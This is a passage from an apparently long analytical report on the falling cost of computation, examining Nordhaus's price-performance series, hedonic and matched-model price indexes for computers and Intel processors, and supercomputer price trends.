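User cost can also confuse anyone who combines this series with others. AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence for AI forecasts, reposted the 2001 data as *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset*, with a warning that the figures appear to differ by orders of magnitude from those in other sources. It had not investigated why. One likely reason is that many other datasets divide the machine's whole purchase price by its performance, while the 2001 version counted only the capital cost of each second of computing.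 It charged 40% a year for interest and depreciation, which made that cost about one 18-millionth of the purchase price.

### Growth between median machines

Nordhaus measures growth in two ways. In the simpler one, he sorts the machines into periods, mostly decades, and takes the median cost, power and memory in each. The three medians for a period may come from different machines. He then calculates the logarithmic growth rate from one period's median to the next.

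The median cost of a million computations fell from $0.000592 in the 1970s to $0.0000473 in the 1980s, a ratio of 12.5. Dividing the natural logarithm of that ratio, 2.53, by the published rate of 28.8% a year implies a gap of 8.8 years between the two periods. The implied gaps between other postwar periods range from about 7 to 13 years, so the calculation evidently uses typical dates for the machines rather than uniform ten-year steps.

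The published median cost for the 1950s, $76.40, is almost certainly a misprint. It is three times the $25.70 for the 1940s, yet the published growth rate shows the cost falling 38.9% a year between the two decades. A value of $0.764 fits both this rate and the next one, so the rates are safer to use than the medians.

### The spline regression

The second method is a spline regression, which fits joined straight segments to the logarithm of cost. The slope may change at chosen dates, called knots, but the line cannot jump. Nordhaus put knots at 1945 and every ten years after that until 1995:

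ln(cost) = a + b₀ × year + b₁ × (years since 1945) + b₂ × (years since 1955) + … + b₆ × (years since 1995)

Each "years since" variable is zero until its knot and then rises by one a year. A coefficient therefore measures the change in slope at a knot, and the slope in any segment is the sum of the coefficients up to that point. The first three coefficients, −0.006, −0.445 and 0.026, add up to −0.425, so between 1955 and 1965 the cost of computation fell at a logarithmic rate of 42.5% a year. The doubling time is 0.693 / 0.425, or 1.6 years.

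The table compares the results of the two methods. All rates are logarithmic.

| Spline segment | Yearly fall in cost | Doubling time | Median machines | Yearly fall in cost | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 1.5 years | 1940s to 1950s | 38.9% | 1.8 years |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 1.6 years | 1950s to 1960s | 42.7% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 1.9 years | 1960s to 1970s | 31.1% | 2.2 years |
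| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 3.2 years | 1970s to 1980s | 28.8% | 2.4 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 0.9 years | 1980s to 1990s | 74.2% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.1 years | 1990s to 2000–2006 | 60.6% | 1.1 years |

Both methods show a slow stretch in the middle and very fast progress afterward. Their estimates differ most for the slow stretch, where the doubling time is 3.2 years by one method and 2.4 by the other. Nordhaus writes that he could not resolve the timing or cause of the slowdown.

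The evidence does not establish that all six doubling times differ. Only the changes of slope at 1945 and 1985 are clearly different from zero, at more than six standard errors each. The slowdown at 1975 is borderline, at 1.9 standard errors, and the changes at 1955, 1965 and 1995 are all within 1.2 standard errors of zero. Also, because the segments must join, a fitted line that falls too slowly in one decade tends to fall too fast in the next. From 1975 to 1995, which covers the slowest and fastest decades, the average rate is 48% and the doubling time is 1.4 years.

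Nordhaus also gives averages for longer periods, each based on more machines. Cost fell 37% a year from 1945 to 1980 and 64% a year after 1980, which gives doubling times of 1.9 and 1.1 years. Over the whole period since 1945, cost fell 45% a year, which gives a doubling time of 1.5 years.

Individual machines can lie far from any of these lines. In Nordhaus's 2002 regression, a machine's cost typically differed from the fitted value by a factor of about 3.5. The regression still accounted for 97.5% of the variation because costs ranged over more than ten orders of magnitude. With that range, almost any downward-sloping line after 1940 would fit well, so the 97.5% does not show that the classes of machine share a trend.

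### The break around 1944

The spline is almost flat before 1945. Cost fell by an estimated 0.6% a year, with a standard error of 1.0%, so the data are compatible with no progress. The medians show slow gains of 1% to 5% a year up to the 1940s.

To date the change, Nordhaus used a Chow test to compare periods instead of machine classes. He repeated the test for each possible break year, and dividing the data at 1944 gave the best fit. The date of the break is much less certain than its existence. Nordhaus adds that the data give little confidence in choosing 1944 over neighbouring years. His 2001 and 2002 versions put the break at 1940, and the knot in the 2007 spline is at 1945.

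Some of this uncertainty comes from the 1940s, when old and new technologies with very different costs overlapped. According to Nordhaus's 2002 list, a computation on the Bell Labs Model V of 1947, which used electromechanical relays, cost about 1,300 times as much as one on the IBM 604 of 1948, which used vacuum tubes. The best-fitting break could move if a few machines of either kind had appeared a year or two earlier or later.

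The break is also a change of machine class. Nearly all the devices from before 1938 are office calculators and punched-card tabulators, and those from after the war are computers for armies, universities and large companies. A Marchant desk calculator of 1935 cost about $3,700 in 1996 dollars, while the Univac I of 1951 cost about $4 million. Most offices with a desk calculator could not switch to a Univac, so the postwar fall in cost at first applied to a small number of large buyers. It is weak evidence of how quickly desk calculators were improving.

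### A sample that moved to smaller machines

Between the 1970s and the 1980s, median computer power only doubled, from about 75 million to 150 million times hand speed, and median memory halved, from 4.1 million to 2.05 million bits. Yet the cost of a computation fell 29% a year, probably because the sample shifted from mainframes and minicomputers to personal computers, which were weaker but much cheaper. Nordhaus does not discuss this shift, so the explanation is an inference from his tables.

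Nordhaus's 2002 machine list supports the inference. In 1996 dollars, the median machine cost $531,000 in the 1970s and $7,300 in the 1980s. Only four of the 29 machines from the 1970s cost less than $15,000, compared with 22 of the 31 from the 1980s. The four were all early home computers, such as the Apple II.

The small machines also gave more computing per dollar. In 1985, a computation on the VAX 785 minicomputer cost 33 times as much as one on the IBM PC/AT. A shift toward small machines in the list therefore makes progress look faster. Across all the machines in the list, the average cost of a computation fell by 38 log points a year between the two decades, so computing per dollar doubled every 1.8 years. For machines that cost more than $50,000, the average fell by only 27 log points a year, a doubling every 2.5 years. The second rate is rough because the list has just eight such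 machines from the 1980s. The gap between the two rates suggests a composition effect of around ten log points a year.

The same list contains a distortion in the opposite direction. The VAX-11/780 is by convention a 1 MIPS machine, but its rating in the list is 6.4. The VAX 785, a later model with a faster clock, has a rating of 1.7. The first rating is an average of the Moravec and Knight formulas, and the second comes from McCallum's compilation. As a result, the cost of a computation appears to rise almost threefold from the 780 to the 785.

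Thirteen of the 29 machines from the 1970s have averaged ratings. If the formulas overrate all 13 as much as they overrate the VAX, correcting the ratings would add about eight percentage points to the yearly fall in cost between the two decades. That would offset most of the composition effect.

The change of ratings comes around 1980, in the middle of the spline's slow segment, and could explain part of the slowdown. That depends on whether the 2007 dataset kept the old ratings, which the article's tables do not show. Either way, a doubling time of 3.2 years for 1975 to 1985 is weak evidence that engineers made slower progress in those years.

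By the 1990s, almost every machine in the 2002 list is a desktop computer. Nordhaus excluded recent supercomputers. The mix of machines changes much less from then on, so the growth rates for the last part of the series nearly describe a single class of machine.

### Checks on the performance index

Nordhaus tested the index against other measures of speed. It grew at almost the same rate as addition speed between 1900 and 1978, but about 10% a year faster than processor clock speed between 1938 and 2006. The second result is expected because later processors did more work per clock tick.

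He and Weese also compared how quickly performance per constant dollar improved on different personal computer benchmarks. Across 30 machines from late 1998 to late 1999, it improved by 38% a year on SYSmark98, which times office programs, and by 24% on WorldBench, a similar test by the magazine *PC World*. The standard errors are about 20 percentage points, too large to tell from a single year of data whether the two rates differ. Across seven machines from the mid-1990s, the rates on SPEC and WorldBench were nearly identical, at 67% and 66%.

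The longest comparison covers 1992 to 2002. WorldBench performance per dollar rose 52% a year, doubling every 1.3 years, while Nordhaus's index rose 62% a year, doubling every 1.1 years. The standard errors are two and three percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Part of it may arise because the two samples contain different machines. Another likely reason is that the speed of office programs also depends on the disk and the screen, while SPEC mainly tests the processor. Over ten years the gap amounts to a factor of 2.7, so an office worker may have gained considerably less than the index suggests.

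To check the whole chained index for drift, the economist Ray Fair timed simple arithmetic on a 1.7-gigahertz Dell computer. It did 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds and a trillion additions in 315 seconds. Using these times and Moravec's formula, Nordhaus calculates that the computer is 4.7 × 10¹¹ times as powerful as hand calculation. The chained index gives 4.1 × 10¹¹, and Nordhaus concludes that chaining has caused no obvious drift.

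The agreement may be less close than it appears. Putting these times into the formula as printed, with the published values for hand calculation and 256 megabytes of memory for the Dell, gives about 1.5 × 10¹¹. The article omits the intermediate steps that would explain the difference. Even a threefold error, spread over the years since 1944, would change the growth rate by only about two percentage points. The test also compares only the two ends of the chain, so it cannot detect an error in a 1970s link that a later link cancels.

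Computers can now do things that no earlier machine could, and Nordhaus argues that this makes the measured fall in cost too small. An index based on the tasks of 1900, which were mostly addition, would show about the same fall as his, but one based on modern tasks would show a larger fall, since nobody in 1900 could buy a simulation of a car crash at any price. Each benchmark includes only what the computers of its time could do, so the chained index leaves out the value of new abilities.

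The argument is convincing for the period since hand calculation as a whole, but less so for recent decades. In the 2002 version, Nordhaus limited it to the years before 1990 because benchmarks had given conflicting results since then. The WorldBench comparison suggests the opposite error, that the index rises too fast for ordinary users. The index also leaves out the costs and benefits of software, networks and other complements to the machine.

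### How the estimate changed between versions

The working paper of July 2001 reports that performance per dollar improved by 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. The 2007 article gives 45% a year since 1945. Nearly all of this ten-percentage-point difference comes from the units rather than from slower progress.

The 55% is an ordinary compound rate. In the tables of Nordhaus's 2001 version, the cost of a million computations falls from $20,900 in 1940 to $0.000000043 in 2001. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 26.9, and dividing by 61 years gives a logarithmic rate of 44% a year, or 55% compounded. The 45% in the 2007 article is already logarithmic and corresponds to 57% compounded, slightly higher than the 2001 estimate.

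| | 2001 version | 2002 version | 2007 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 107 | 187 | 253 |
| Deflator | Consumer prices | GDP price index | GDP price index |
| Depreciation rate in the text | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Start of fast progress | 1940 | 1940 | 1945 |
| Average improvement since then, as published | 55% | 49% | 45% |
| Same rate in logarithmic form | 44% | 40% | 45% |
| Doubling time | 1.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |
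| Slowest decade since the break (logarithmic rate) | 1960s (19%) | 1970s (25%) | 1975–1985 (22%) |
| Fastest decade (logarithmic rate) | 1980s (63%) | 1990–2001 (59%) | 1985–1995 (74%) |

The sample more than doubled, and some of the data changed too. Between the first two versions, the estimated cost of a million computations in 1940 fell from $20,900 to about $5,000. This revision alone lowers the yearly rate of improvement by more than two percentage points, because the cost starts from a lower level. The depreciation rate probably had no such effect, because the capital costs in the 2002 list fit a total charge of 20% a year for interest and depreciation, as in the 2007 article, although the 2002 text describes a charge of 30%.

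The average doubling time since the 1940s is between 1.5 and 1.7 years in all three versions, but the estimates for single decades vary more. The slowest decade moves from the 1960s to 1975–1985 as the sample and the knots change.

The record rate of 74% a year for 1985 to 1995, a doubling every 0.93 years, also appears only in the 2007 article. Nordhaus's 2002 list contains six personal computers from those years, starting with the IBM PC/AT, whose ratings come from McCallum's compilation. A straight line through their costs falls by 59% a year, a doubling every 1.2 years. Six machines are too few to settle the matter, but they are all of one class with ratings from one source, and they suggest that 0.93 years is at the fast end of what the evidence supports.

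## Official and quality-adjusted price indexes

Nordhaus could pool different machines because he gave each one a single performance score. Government statisticians usually have no such score, so they must compare computers that differ in speed, memory, disk space and many other features. They want an index that tracks the price of a computer of constant quality. A hedonic index uses regression to remove the part of a price change that comes from changes in features. A matched-model index tracks only the prices of models that stay the same from one period to the next.

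The choice of price index can greatly affect the estimated halving time. In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2017), Byrne, Oliner and Sichel found that a hedonic index for Intel's desktop processors fell 42% a year between 2009 and 2013, while a matched-model index fell only 6% a year. At those rates, the price of a processor of constant quality halves in 1.3 years by the hedonic index and 11 years by the matched-model index.

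### How a hedonic regression works

Nordhaus traces the economics of the computer to a 1967 article by Gregory Chow, who also devised the Chow test. Chow measured the performance of mainframes by multiplication time, memory size and access time, which is how long a machine takes to fetch an item from memory. With data from two years, a regression on these features can take the form

ln(rent) = a + b₁ ln(multiplication time) + b₂ ln(memory) + b₃ ln(access time) + d·D

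where D is zero in the first year and one in the second. The coefficient d is then the change in the logarithm of rent that the three features do not explain.

Suppose three machines have the same multiplication and access times, so that only memory matters:

| Machine | Memory | Monthly rent, year 1 | Monthly rent, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 unit | $1,000 | withdrawn |
| B | 4 units | $2,000 | $1,400 |
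| C | 16 units | not yet available | $2,800 |

In each year, a machine with four times the memory rents for twice as much, so b₂ is ln 2 / ln 4 = 0.5. The average logarithm of rent rose by 0.336 between the two years. The average machine also had four times as much memory in the second year, which alone would raise the average logarithm by 0.5 × ln 4 = 0.693. The difference, 0.336 − 0.693 = −0.357, is d, and e^(−0.357) is 0.70. The rent for a machine of constant quality therefore fell by 30%, although the average rent rose by 40%.

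Berndt, Dulberger and Rappaport (2000), in *Price and Quality of Desktop and Mobile Personal Computers*, report that Chow's quality-adjusted rents fell about 21% a year between 1960 and 1965, a rate that halves them every 2.9 years.

This halving time differs from the doubling time of price-performance. In the example, the typical rent per unit of memory fell by 65%, much more than the hedonic index, because customers paid only twice as much for four times the memory. The two measures agree when price rises in proportion to performance (b₂ = 1). If price rises more steeply than performance, the hedonic index falls faster than the cost per unit of performance.

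Changes in profit margins also affect a hedonic index. In *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's*, Pakes (2003) derives the price predicted from a product's features as the expected production cost plus the expected markup, which depends on what competitors sell. For example, Berndt, Griliches and Rappaport (1993), in *Econometric Estimates of Prices Indexes for Personal Computers in the 1990s*, estimate that quality-adjusted desktop prices fell 9% in 1991 and 56% in 1992. Computers improved a lot in 1992, but IBM, Dell and Compaq also cut their list prices sharply to compete with cheaper brands. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel warn against interpreting movements in chip prices as changes in the pace of technology, even over moderately long periods.

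### How a matched-model index works

In the example above, only machine B is available in both years. Its rent falls by 30%, from $2,000 to $1,400, so a matched-model index also falls by 30%. When several models are available in both years, statisticians average their price changes.

The two methods agree here because the owner of machine B cut its rent enough to compete with machine C. If old models keep their prices until they leave the market, a matched-model index misses most of the progress. A 1986 study by IBM researchers, which Berndt and colleagues review in their 2000 paper, applied both methods to computer processors from 1972 to 1984. The hedonic index fell 19.2% a year, which gives a halving time of 3.3 years, while the matched-model index fell 8.5% a year, which gives 7.8 years.

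Pakes adds that the surviving models are a biased sample. Shops tend to stop selling computers that newer ones have made poor value, so a matched-model index loses the models whose market value has fallen most. In Pakes's data on personal computers from 1995 to 1999, only about 15% of models survived from one year to the next. The hedonic index fell by an average of about 16% a year, while the average change in two matched-model indexes was close to zero. The gap was widest between 1997 and 1998, when Intel's Pentium II processor displaced 92% of the older machines. That year the hedonic index fell 30%, one matched-model index fell 8%, and the other rose 9%. The two matched-model indexes used the same few surviving models and differed only in how they weighted and averaged them.

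Having few matches can also make the index erratic. In the 1993 study, Berndt and colleagues found a matched-model decline of 19% a year between 1989 and 1992, compared with about 30% for hedonic indexes. Nearly all of the matched-model decline came in 1992, when they could match only 14 of 630 models.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the producer price index, combined the two methods. According to Holdway's *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index*, the bureau estimated its regressions on computers from a single period, partly because computers' features changed so quickly. It used the results only to put a dollar value on features that had changed. Suppose a manufacturer replaces a $1,500 computer with a new model at the same price, and the regression values the extra memory at $100. The bureau subtracts the $100 from the new price, compares the resulting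 $1,400 with the old $1,500, and records a fall of 6.7%.

This recovers some of the lost models but not all. Pakes reports that, in a typical month, the bureau could match 85% of computers exactly and another 12% after an adjustment, and dropped the remaining 3%. At that rate, it would drop about 30% of the sample over a year.

### Why official indexes fell more slowly than Nordhaus's

Nordhaus compares his index with official and academic ones, all adjusted for general inflation. His own rates are logarithmic, but he does not specify in his table whether the others are, so the halving times below cover both cases.

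| Index | Period | Yearly real decline | Halving time if the rate is logarithmic | Halving time if it is a simple yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national accounts, computers and peripherals | 1969–2004 | 18.7% | 3.7 years | 3.3 years |
| The same | 1990–2004 | 17.8% | 3.9 years | 3.5 years |
| US national accounts, personal computers | 1990–2004 | 28.6% | 2.4 years | 2.1 years |
| US producer prices, personal computers and workstations | 1993–2004 | 31.2% | 2.2 years | 1.9 years |
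| Academic study, desktop computers | 1990–1998 | 37.2% | 1.9 years | 1.5 years |
| Academic study, personal computers | 1989–1999 | 38.3% | 1.8 years | 1.4 years |
| Nordhaus, computer power | 1969–2005 | 50.7% | 1.4 years | – |
| Nordhaus, computer power | 1990–2002 | 57.5% | 1.2 years | – |

The article's text gives 23% instead of 18.7% for the national accounts from 1969 to 2004. A change of units may explain the difference, because when prices fall by 18.7% a year, a dollar buys 23.0% more each year. But the text calls the 23% a logarithmic rate, which would not fit this explanation.

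Some of the gap between the official indexes and Nordhaus's arises because they cover different equipment. For 1990 to 2004, the national accounts show prices falling 28.6% a year for personal computers but only 17.8% for all computers and peripherals, which include printers and displays. That difference of about 11 percentage points is more than a quarter of the gap between 17.8% and Nordhaus's 57.5%. Both official figures come from the same agency, so the difference between them isn't evidence for or against hedonic methods.

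One of Nordhaus's two explanations is that official indexes adjust for components, while his index measures how quickly a machine completes tasks. Until 2003, the Bureau of Labor Statistics used a regression for desktop computers that included clock speed, memory, disk size and extras such as a DVD drive, but no benchmark score. If components become a poor guide to performance, an index that adjusts for them misses part of the improvement.

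That did not happen to personal computers in the 1990s. Paul Chwelos, whose doctoral research provides the 37.2% in the table, estimated hedonic indexes for the same machines from benchmark scores and from technical features. Berndt and colleagues report in their 2000 review that laptop prices fell 39.6% a year when measured with benchmark scores and 40.0% with technical features. For desktops, the rates were about 32% and 35%. Prices therefore fell slightly faster when measured with technical features, whereas the explanation requires them to fall more slowly.

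The other explanation, which Nordhaus considers more important, is that computers increasingly do more than compute. In the $809 Dell desktop of 2005, the processor accounted for only $218. Prices for the other parts, such as drives and software, probably fell more slowly than the price of computation. A hedonic index for the whole computer should include these parts, so it should also fall more slowly.

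Nordhaus's estimate that leaving these parts out would raise his own index's yearly decline from 45% to 48% does not test this directly, but its assumptions allow a rough test. If computation's share of a computer's value fell steadily from 100% in 1965 to 25% in 2005, it averaged 62.5%. If the price of computation fell 48% a year and nothing else in the machine became cheaper, the quality-adjusted price of the whole computer would have fallen by 0.625 × 48%, or 30% a year.

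This decline is still faster than the 18.7% or 23% in the national accounts. The other parts did become cheaper; for example, the cost of hard disks fell at a logarithmic rate of 58% a year in the data that Farmer and Lafond used. The growing share of non-computing parts can therefore explain at most about 20 of the roughly 30 percentage points between the national accounts and Nordhaus's index, and probably much less. Part of the remainder must come from peripherals and differences in data and method.

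### Can desktops and portables share one regression?

A hedonic regression on several classes of computer assumes that buyers of every class pay the same percentage more for a given improvement in speed, memory or disk space, which is a stronger assumption than a shared time trend. Portable computers are a natural test because they contain the same kinds of parts as desktops, but buyers also pay for small size and low weight.

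In their 1993 paper, the working version of a 1995 journal article, Berndt and colleagues used list prices for 1,456 desktops and 427 portables sold in the United States between 1989 and 1992. They rejected a single regression for both types at the 1% level, with an F statistic of 13.47 against a critical value of 1.49. They also rejected it when they gave portables their own intercept.

Pooling desktops and portables hardly affected the index for the market as a whole. A single regression on all the machines gave a price fall of 29.0% a year, and separate regressions for each class, combined using revenue weights, gave 29.6%. Both rates imply a halving time of 2.0 years. Pooling did hide a difference between the classes, since desktop prices fell 32% a year, halving every 1.8 years, and portable prices fell 24% a year, halving every 2.5 years. The combined rate was close to the desktop rate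 because desktops brought in between 76% and 88% of the revenue each year.

Berndt and colleagues (2000) extended the test to 9,042 observations from 1976 to 1999. They tested each year separately from 1983, when the first portables appear in their data. They could not reject shared coefficients for 1984 to 1986, but they rejected them in every year from 1987 to 1999 except 1997. The early results are weak evidence that the classes were alike, because the sample has only 16 to 32 portables in each of those three years. Berndt and Rappaport (2001) later published a historical overview under the same title as the 2000 study.

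By the late 1990s, desktops and portables were priced very differently. A desktop with a 10% faster processor cost about 7% more, but a portable with a 10% faster processor cost only 3% more. Extra disk space raised the price of a portable by three times the percentage it did for a desktop. A notebook cost about 2.5 times as much as a desktop with the same speed, memory and disk.

The coefficients also changed from year to year, so the estimated price change between two years depends on which computer the statistician prices. This makes it hard to tell which class improved faster. The statistician can take the average features of the earlier year's computers and estimate what they would cost in both years, or do the same with the later year's features. The table shows what each choice implies for 1986 to 1999, calculated from the published indexes.

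| Method | Yearly fall, desktops | Halving time | Yearly fall, portables | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same coefficients in all years | 33% | 1.7 years | 23% | 2.7 years |
| Coefficients change, earlier year's features | 34% | 1.6 years | 28% | 2.1 years |
| Coefficients change, later year's features | 24% | 2.6 years | 27% | 2.2 years |

Quality-adjusted prices fell faster for desktops by the first two methods and for portables by the third. There is strong evidence that features are valued differently in the two classes, but much weaker evidence that prices fell at different rates.

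The Shape of Code's *How has the price of a computer changed over time* (2025) questions whether the 8-bit home computers sold before the IBM PC of 1981 are comparable with later machines. The data give this doubt some support. Quality-adjusted desktop prices fell 18% a year between 1976 and 1983 when the coefficients were the same in all years, but 27% a year when the coefficients could change. The sample also has only ten computers for 1976 and 17 for 1977.

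The pooled index rises by 17% between 1988 and 1989, although prices were falling quickly before and after. Berndt and colleagues attribute the rise to a change in data source. Prices up to 1988 come mainly from advertisements, and those from 1989 are list prices, which were often higher. If prices had actually fallen by 25% between those years, the average decline since 1976 would be about two log points a year faster than published.

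Pakes also rejected the hypothesis that desktop computers from different years share the same regression coefficients. Imposing shared coefficients changed the estimated average price decline only from 16% to 14% a year, but it nearly halved the estimated decline between 1997 and 1998, from 30% to 16%. A shared regression can therefore give a reasonable long-run rate but understate price declines in the years when progress was fastest.

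The estimates differ most between studies. From 1995 to 1999, Pakes's hedonic index for desktops fell 16% a year, a halving time of 3.9 years. The desktop indexes in the 2000 study fell between 28% and 44% a year over the same period, or halving times of 2.1 to 1.2 years. Pakes weighted computer models by sales and controlled for more features, while the 2000 study weighted every model equally. These choices affected the estimates far more than pooling desktops with portables did in 1989 to 1992.

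### Intel's list prices

Until the early 2000s, Intel regularly cut the list prices of older processors as it introduced faster ones. Every desktop processor it launched in 2000 or 2001 had a price cut within a year. The share with a cut that soon fell to about 60% for processors launched from 2004 to 2009, and to about 20% for those launched from 2010 to 2012.

In the simple example, suppose machine B still costs $2,000 in year 2 and a new machine with the same memory costs $1,400. A matched-model index compares machine B only with itself and shows no change. A hedonic regression on every machine for sale shows a fall of 14%, because machine B's high price raises the year 2 average. If the regression leaves machine B out of year 2, the fall is again 30%.

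Byrne and colleagues found the same pattern in Intel's price lists for 2000 to 2013. They matched 177 desktop processors, about half the total, to scores on the SPEC benchmarks and ran a separate regression for each pair of neighbouring years. Their preferred index uses only prices from a processor's first four quarters on the market. The table compares it with their other indexes and the official one.

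| Index | Yearly fall, 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 | Halving time, 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonic, benchmark scores, first-year prices | 42% | 46% | 42% | 1.3 years |
| Hedonic, benchmark scores, all prices | 40% | 42% | 27% | 2.2 years |
| Hedonic, technical features, first-year prices | 41% | 18% | 14% | 4.6 years |
| Producer price index (matched-model) | 48% | 26% | 6% | 11 years |

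All four rates are similar for the period when Intel was still cutting the prices of old processors. They diverge afterwards, although they cover much the same products.

Byrne and colleagues consider two reasons why the list prices stopped falling. Intel may have given large customers unpublished discounts that grew as a processor aged, or it may have charged the list price and sold few old processors. Intel does not publish what customers paid for each model, so Byrne and colleagues cannot tell which explanation is right. Either way, an old processor's list price is a poor guide to what most buyers were paying, which is a good reason to prefer first-year prices.

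Kenneth Flamm, an economist at the University of Texas, doubted the discounts in a 2015 manuscript. He compared Intel's list prices with those on a retail website and found no significant change in the relation between them after 2006. Byrne and colleagues reply that websites serve small buyers, while any discounts would have gone to large computer makers. They cite a report that Intel paid Dell $4.3 billion in rebates between 2003 and 2007.

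The measure of quality has an even larger effect than the choice of prices. Flamm's hedonic index, which measured quality by technical features, slowed sharply after 2004, much like the third index in the table. Clock speed had been a good guide to performance until then, but heat stopped it from rising further, so Intel put several processing cores on each chip and improved their design. The regression on technical features implies that quality did not improve at all after 2010. That is implausible, because average SPEC performance kept rising by 29% a year from 2004 to 2013. Nordhaus's point about components is therefore correct for processors after 2004, though not for the 1990s.

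Even the preferred index overstates how quickly a dollar bought more computation. The average list price of new processors fell 11% a year between 2000 and 2013. Combined with the 29% yearly rise in performance, this means the price per unit of performance fell about 31% a year, so price-performance doubled roughly every 1.9 years. The preferred hedonic index fell about 44% a year from 2004 to 2013, a halving time of 1.2 years. It fell faster because fast processors carried a steep premium. In most years after 2007, a processor with a 10% higher score cost about 28% more, so the regression values each gain in speed at more than the computation it adds. The hedonic rate suits a buyer who needs one very fast processor, while the slower rate suits someone who can spread work over many cheaper ones.

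The same problem could easily affect an official index for AI chips. In Epoch AI's sales data, the price of an H100 fell about 5% a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025, and a matched-model index of H100s alone would show only that decline. Across all the AI chips in the data, the cost of computation fell by 31% a year before adjusting for inflation. Most of the improvement came from buyers moving to newer chips, and a matched-model index would capture it only if sellers cut the prices of older chips to match.

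## Desktop computers, supercomputers and the best machine of each era

Supercomputers are the least like the office and home machines that most price indexes track. Nordhaus left recent supercomputers out of his regressions, but he briefly compared them with personal computers in the 2007 article, by growth in speed and by price. Both comparisons need an adjustment before they are comparable with his other results.

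### The fastest machine on the TOP500 list

The leading machine on the TOP500 list ran at 59.7 gigaFLOP/s in June 1993. IBM's Blue Gene/L led the list in November 2006, at 280,600 gigaFLOP/s. Nordhaus gives the growth as 87% a year and says this is higher than in his sample of smaller computers. The 87% is a compound rate, although he writes that his growth rates are logarithmic. The logarithmic rate is ln(280,600 / 59.7) / 13.4 = 0.63, or 63% a year, which is a doubling every 1.1 years.

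The cost of computation on Nordhaus's smaller machines fell at a logarithmic rate of 61% a year between 1995 and 2006. This is about the same as the 63% logarithmic growth in supercomputer speed, though it looks much slower when that growth is given as an ordinary annual rate of 87%. However, this compares speed per dollar with speed alone. The closest match in his tables is the speed of the median small machine, which grew 54% a year from the 1980s to the 1990s and 37% a year from the 1990s to 2000–2006. The fastest supercomputers did gain speed more quickly, as he says, though he suspects that their makers tuned them to the benchmark.

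The top machine's growth rate was typical of the TOP500 list of supercomputers. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap* (Future of Humanity Institute, 2008), which estimates when computers could simulate a human brain, finds a doubling time of 1.1 years for the list between 1993 and 2008 and uses 1.2 years for the machine in 500th place. It suggests that supercomputers improved faster than single processors because each new supercomputer contained more processors. More processors cost more money, and the list doesn't include prices, so its growth rate doesn't measure price-performance.

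Growth has since slowed. LineShine's 2.198 exaFLOP/s in November 2026 is about 7,800 times Blue Gene/L's score twenty years earlier, a logarithmic growth rate of 45% a year, or a doubling every 1.5 years. If each of Blue Gene/L's 131,072 processors counts as one core, LineShine has 105 times as many cores, and each is about 75 times as fast. Adding cores therefore accounts for roughly half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. TOP500 (2026) reports that the ten leading systems did not change between June and November and that only 27 systems on the list were new, the fewest ever.

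### A supercomputer's price beside a desktop's

Nordhaus's price comparison uses Blue Horizon, an IBM supercomputer with a list price of $50 million in 2002 and a speed of 1,700 gigaFLOP/s. That is about $30,000 per gigaFLOP/s, or 34 times the cost on a Dell desktop of 2004. But the Dell is two years newer. At 61% a year, the cost of computation falls by a factor of 3.4 in two years, so the gap with a 2002 desktop would have been about tenfold. Nordhaus gives only the years, so the true interval could be nearer one year, which would make the gap 19-fold, or nearer three, which would make it about fivefold.

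The tenfold gap is still a rough estimate. Nordhaus does not state whether the 1,700 gigaFLOP/s is a peak or a benchmark speed, and large customers may have paid less than the list price. His desktop speeds are multiples of hand calculation, so comparing them with FLOP/s requires a conversion. He gives a "rough" figure of 475 units per floating-point operation for Blue Gene/L, and a factor-of-two error in that figure would change the gap by a factor of two. Even so, the gap is as large as the one that badly distorted the pooled trend in the earlier two-class example.

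Prices of later supercomputers vary too much for two of them to establish a trend. Sandberg and Bostrom put Roadrunner, the top system of June 2008, at about $100 million for 1.026 petaFLOP/s, or $97 per gigaFLOP/s. Taken at face value, that price implies that the cost per gigaFLOP/s fell 300-fold in the six years after Blue Horizon, halving every nine months. But they also list two machines from about the same date with very different prices per gigaFLOP/s: a "personal supercomputer" called Microwulf at $48 and a Sun server at $496 or more.

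Sandberg and Bostrom nevertheless needed a supercomputer trend for their forecast. They took Roadrunner as the starting point and assumed that price-performance would grow at the same rate as speed, tenfold every 3.7 years. This amounts to assuming that the price of a top machine stays constant. For ordinary computers they used a slower rate based on price data. Their formulas can now be compared with prices that AI Impacts collected in 2017:

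| | Projected cost per gigaFLOP/s in 2017 | Cost found in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Top supercomputers | $0.36 | about $3 |
| Ordinary computers | about $11.50 | $0.71 (cheapest processor in a small sample) |

Supercomputers were projected to be 32 times cheaper than ordinary computers, but at 2017 prices they were four times more expensive. Some of the error in the second row comes from the data, because AI Impacts priced bare processors and used a different benchmark, so the first row is the better test. Top supercomputers cost about eight times as much as projected, within the tenfold uncertainty that Sandberg and Bostrom allowed. From Roadrunner to the 2017 figure, supercomputer price-performance doubled about every 1.8 years, much slower than the 1.1-year doubling time for speed alone.

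### Who took whose data

Several people compiled long price series between 1998 and 2015 to estimate when computers as powerful as a human brain would become affordable. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose performance formula Nordhaus used, plotted 150 computers from 1900 to 1997. According to his *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998), price-performance had risen a thousandfold every 20 years and was by then doing so every 10. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (Muehlhauser and Rieber, 2014) extended a dataset by Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee with recent prices from hardware websites. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compared these efforts and traced the sources of their data.

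| Compilation | Source of the data | Machines | Unit | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Own collection | Calculators to personal computers | MIPS | 2.0 years, later 1.0 |
| Nordhaus, 2001 version | Largely Moravec | Calculators to personal computers | Standardized operations | 1.6 years since 1940 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | McCallum | Home computers to large systems | MIPS | 1.7 years |
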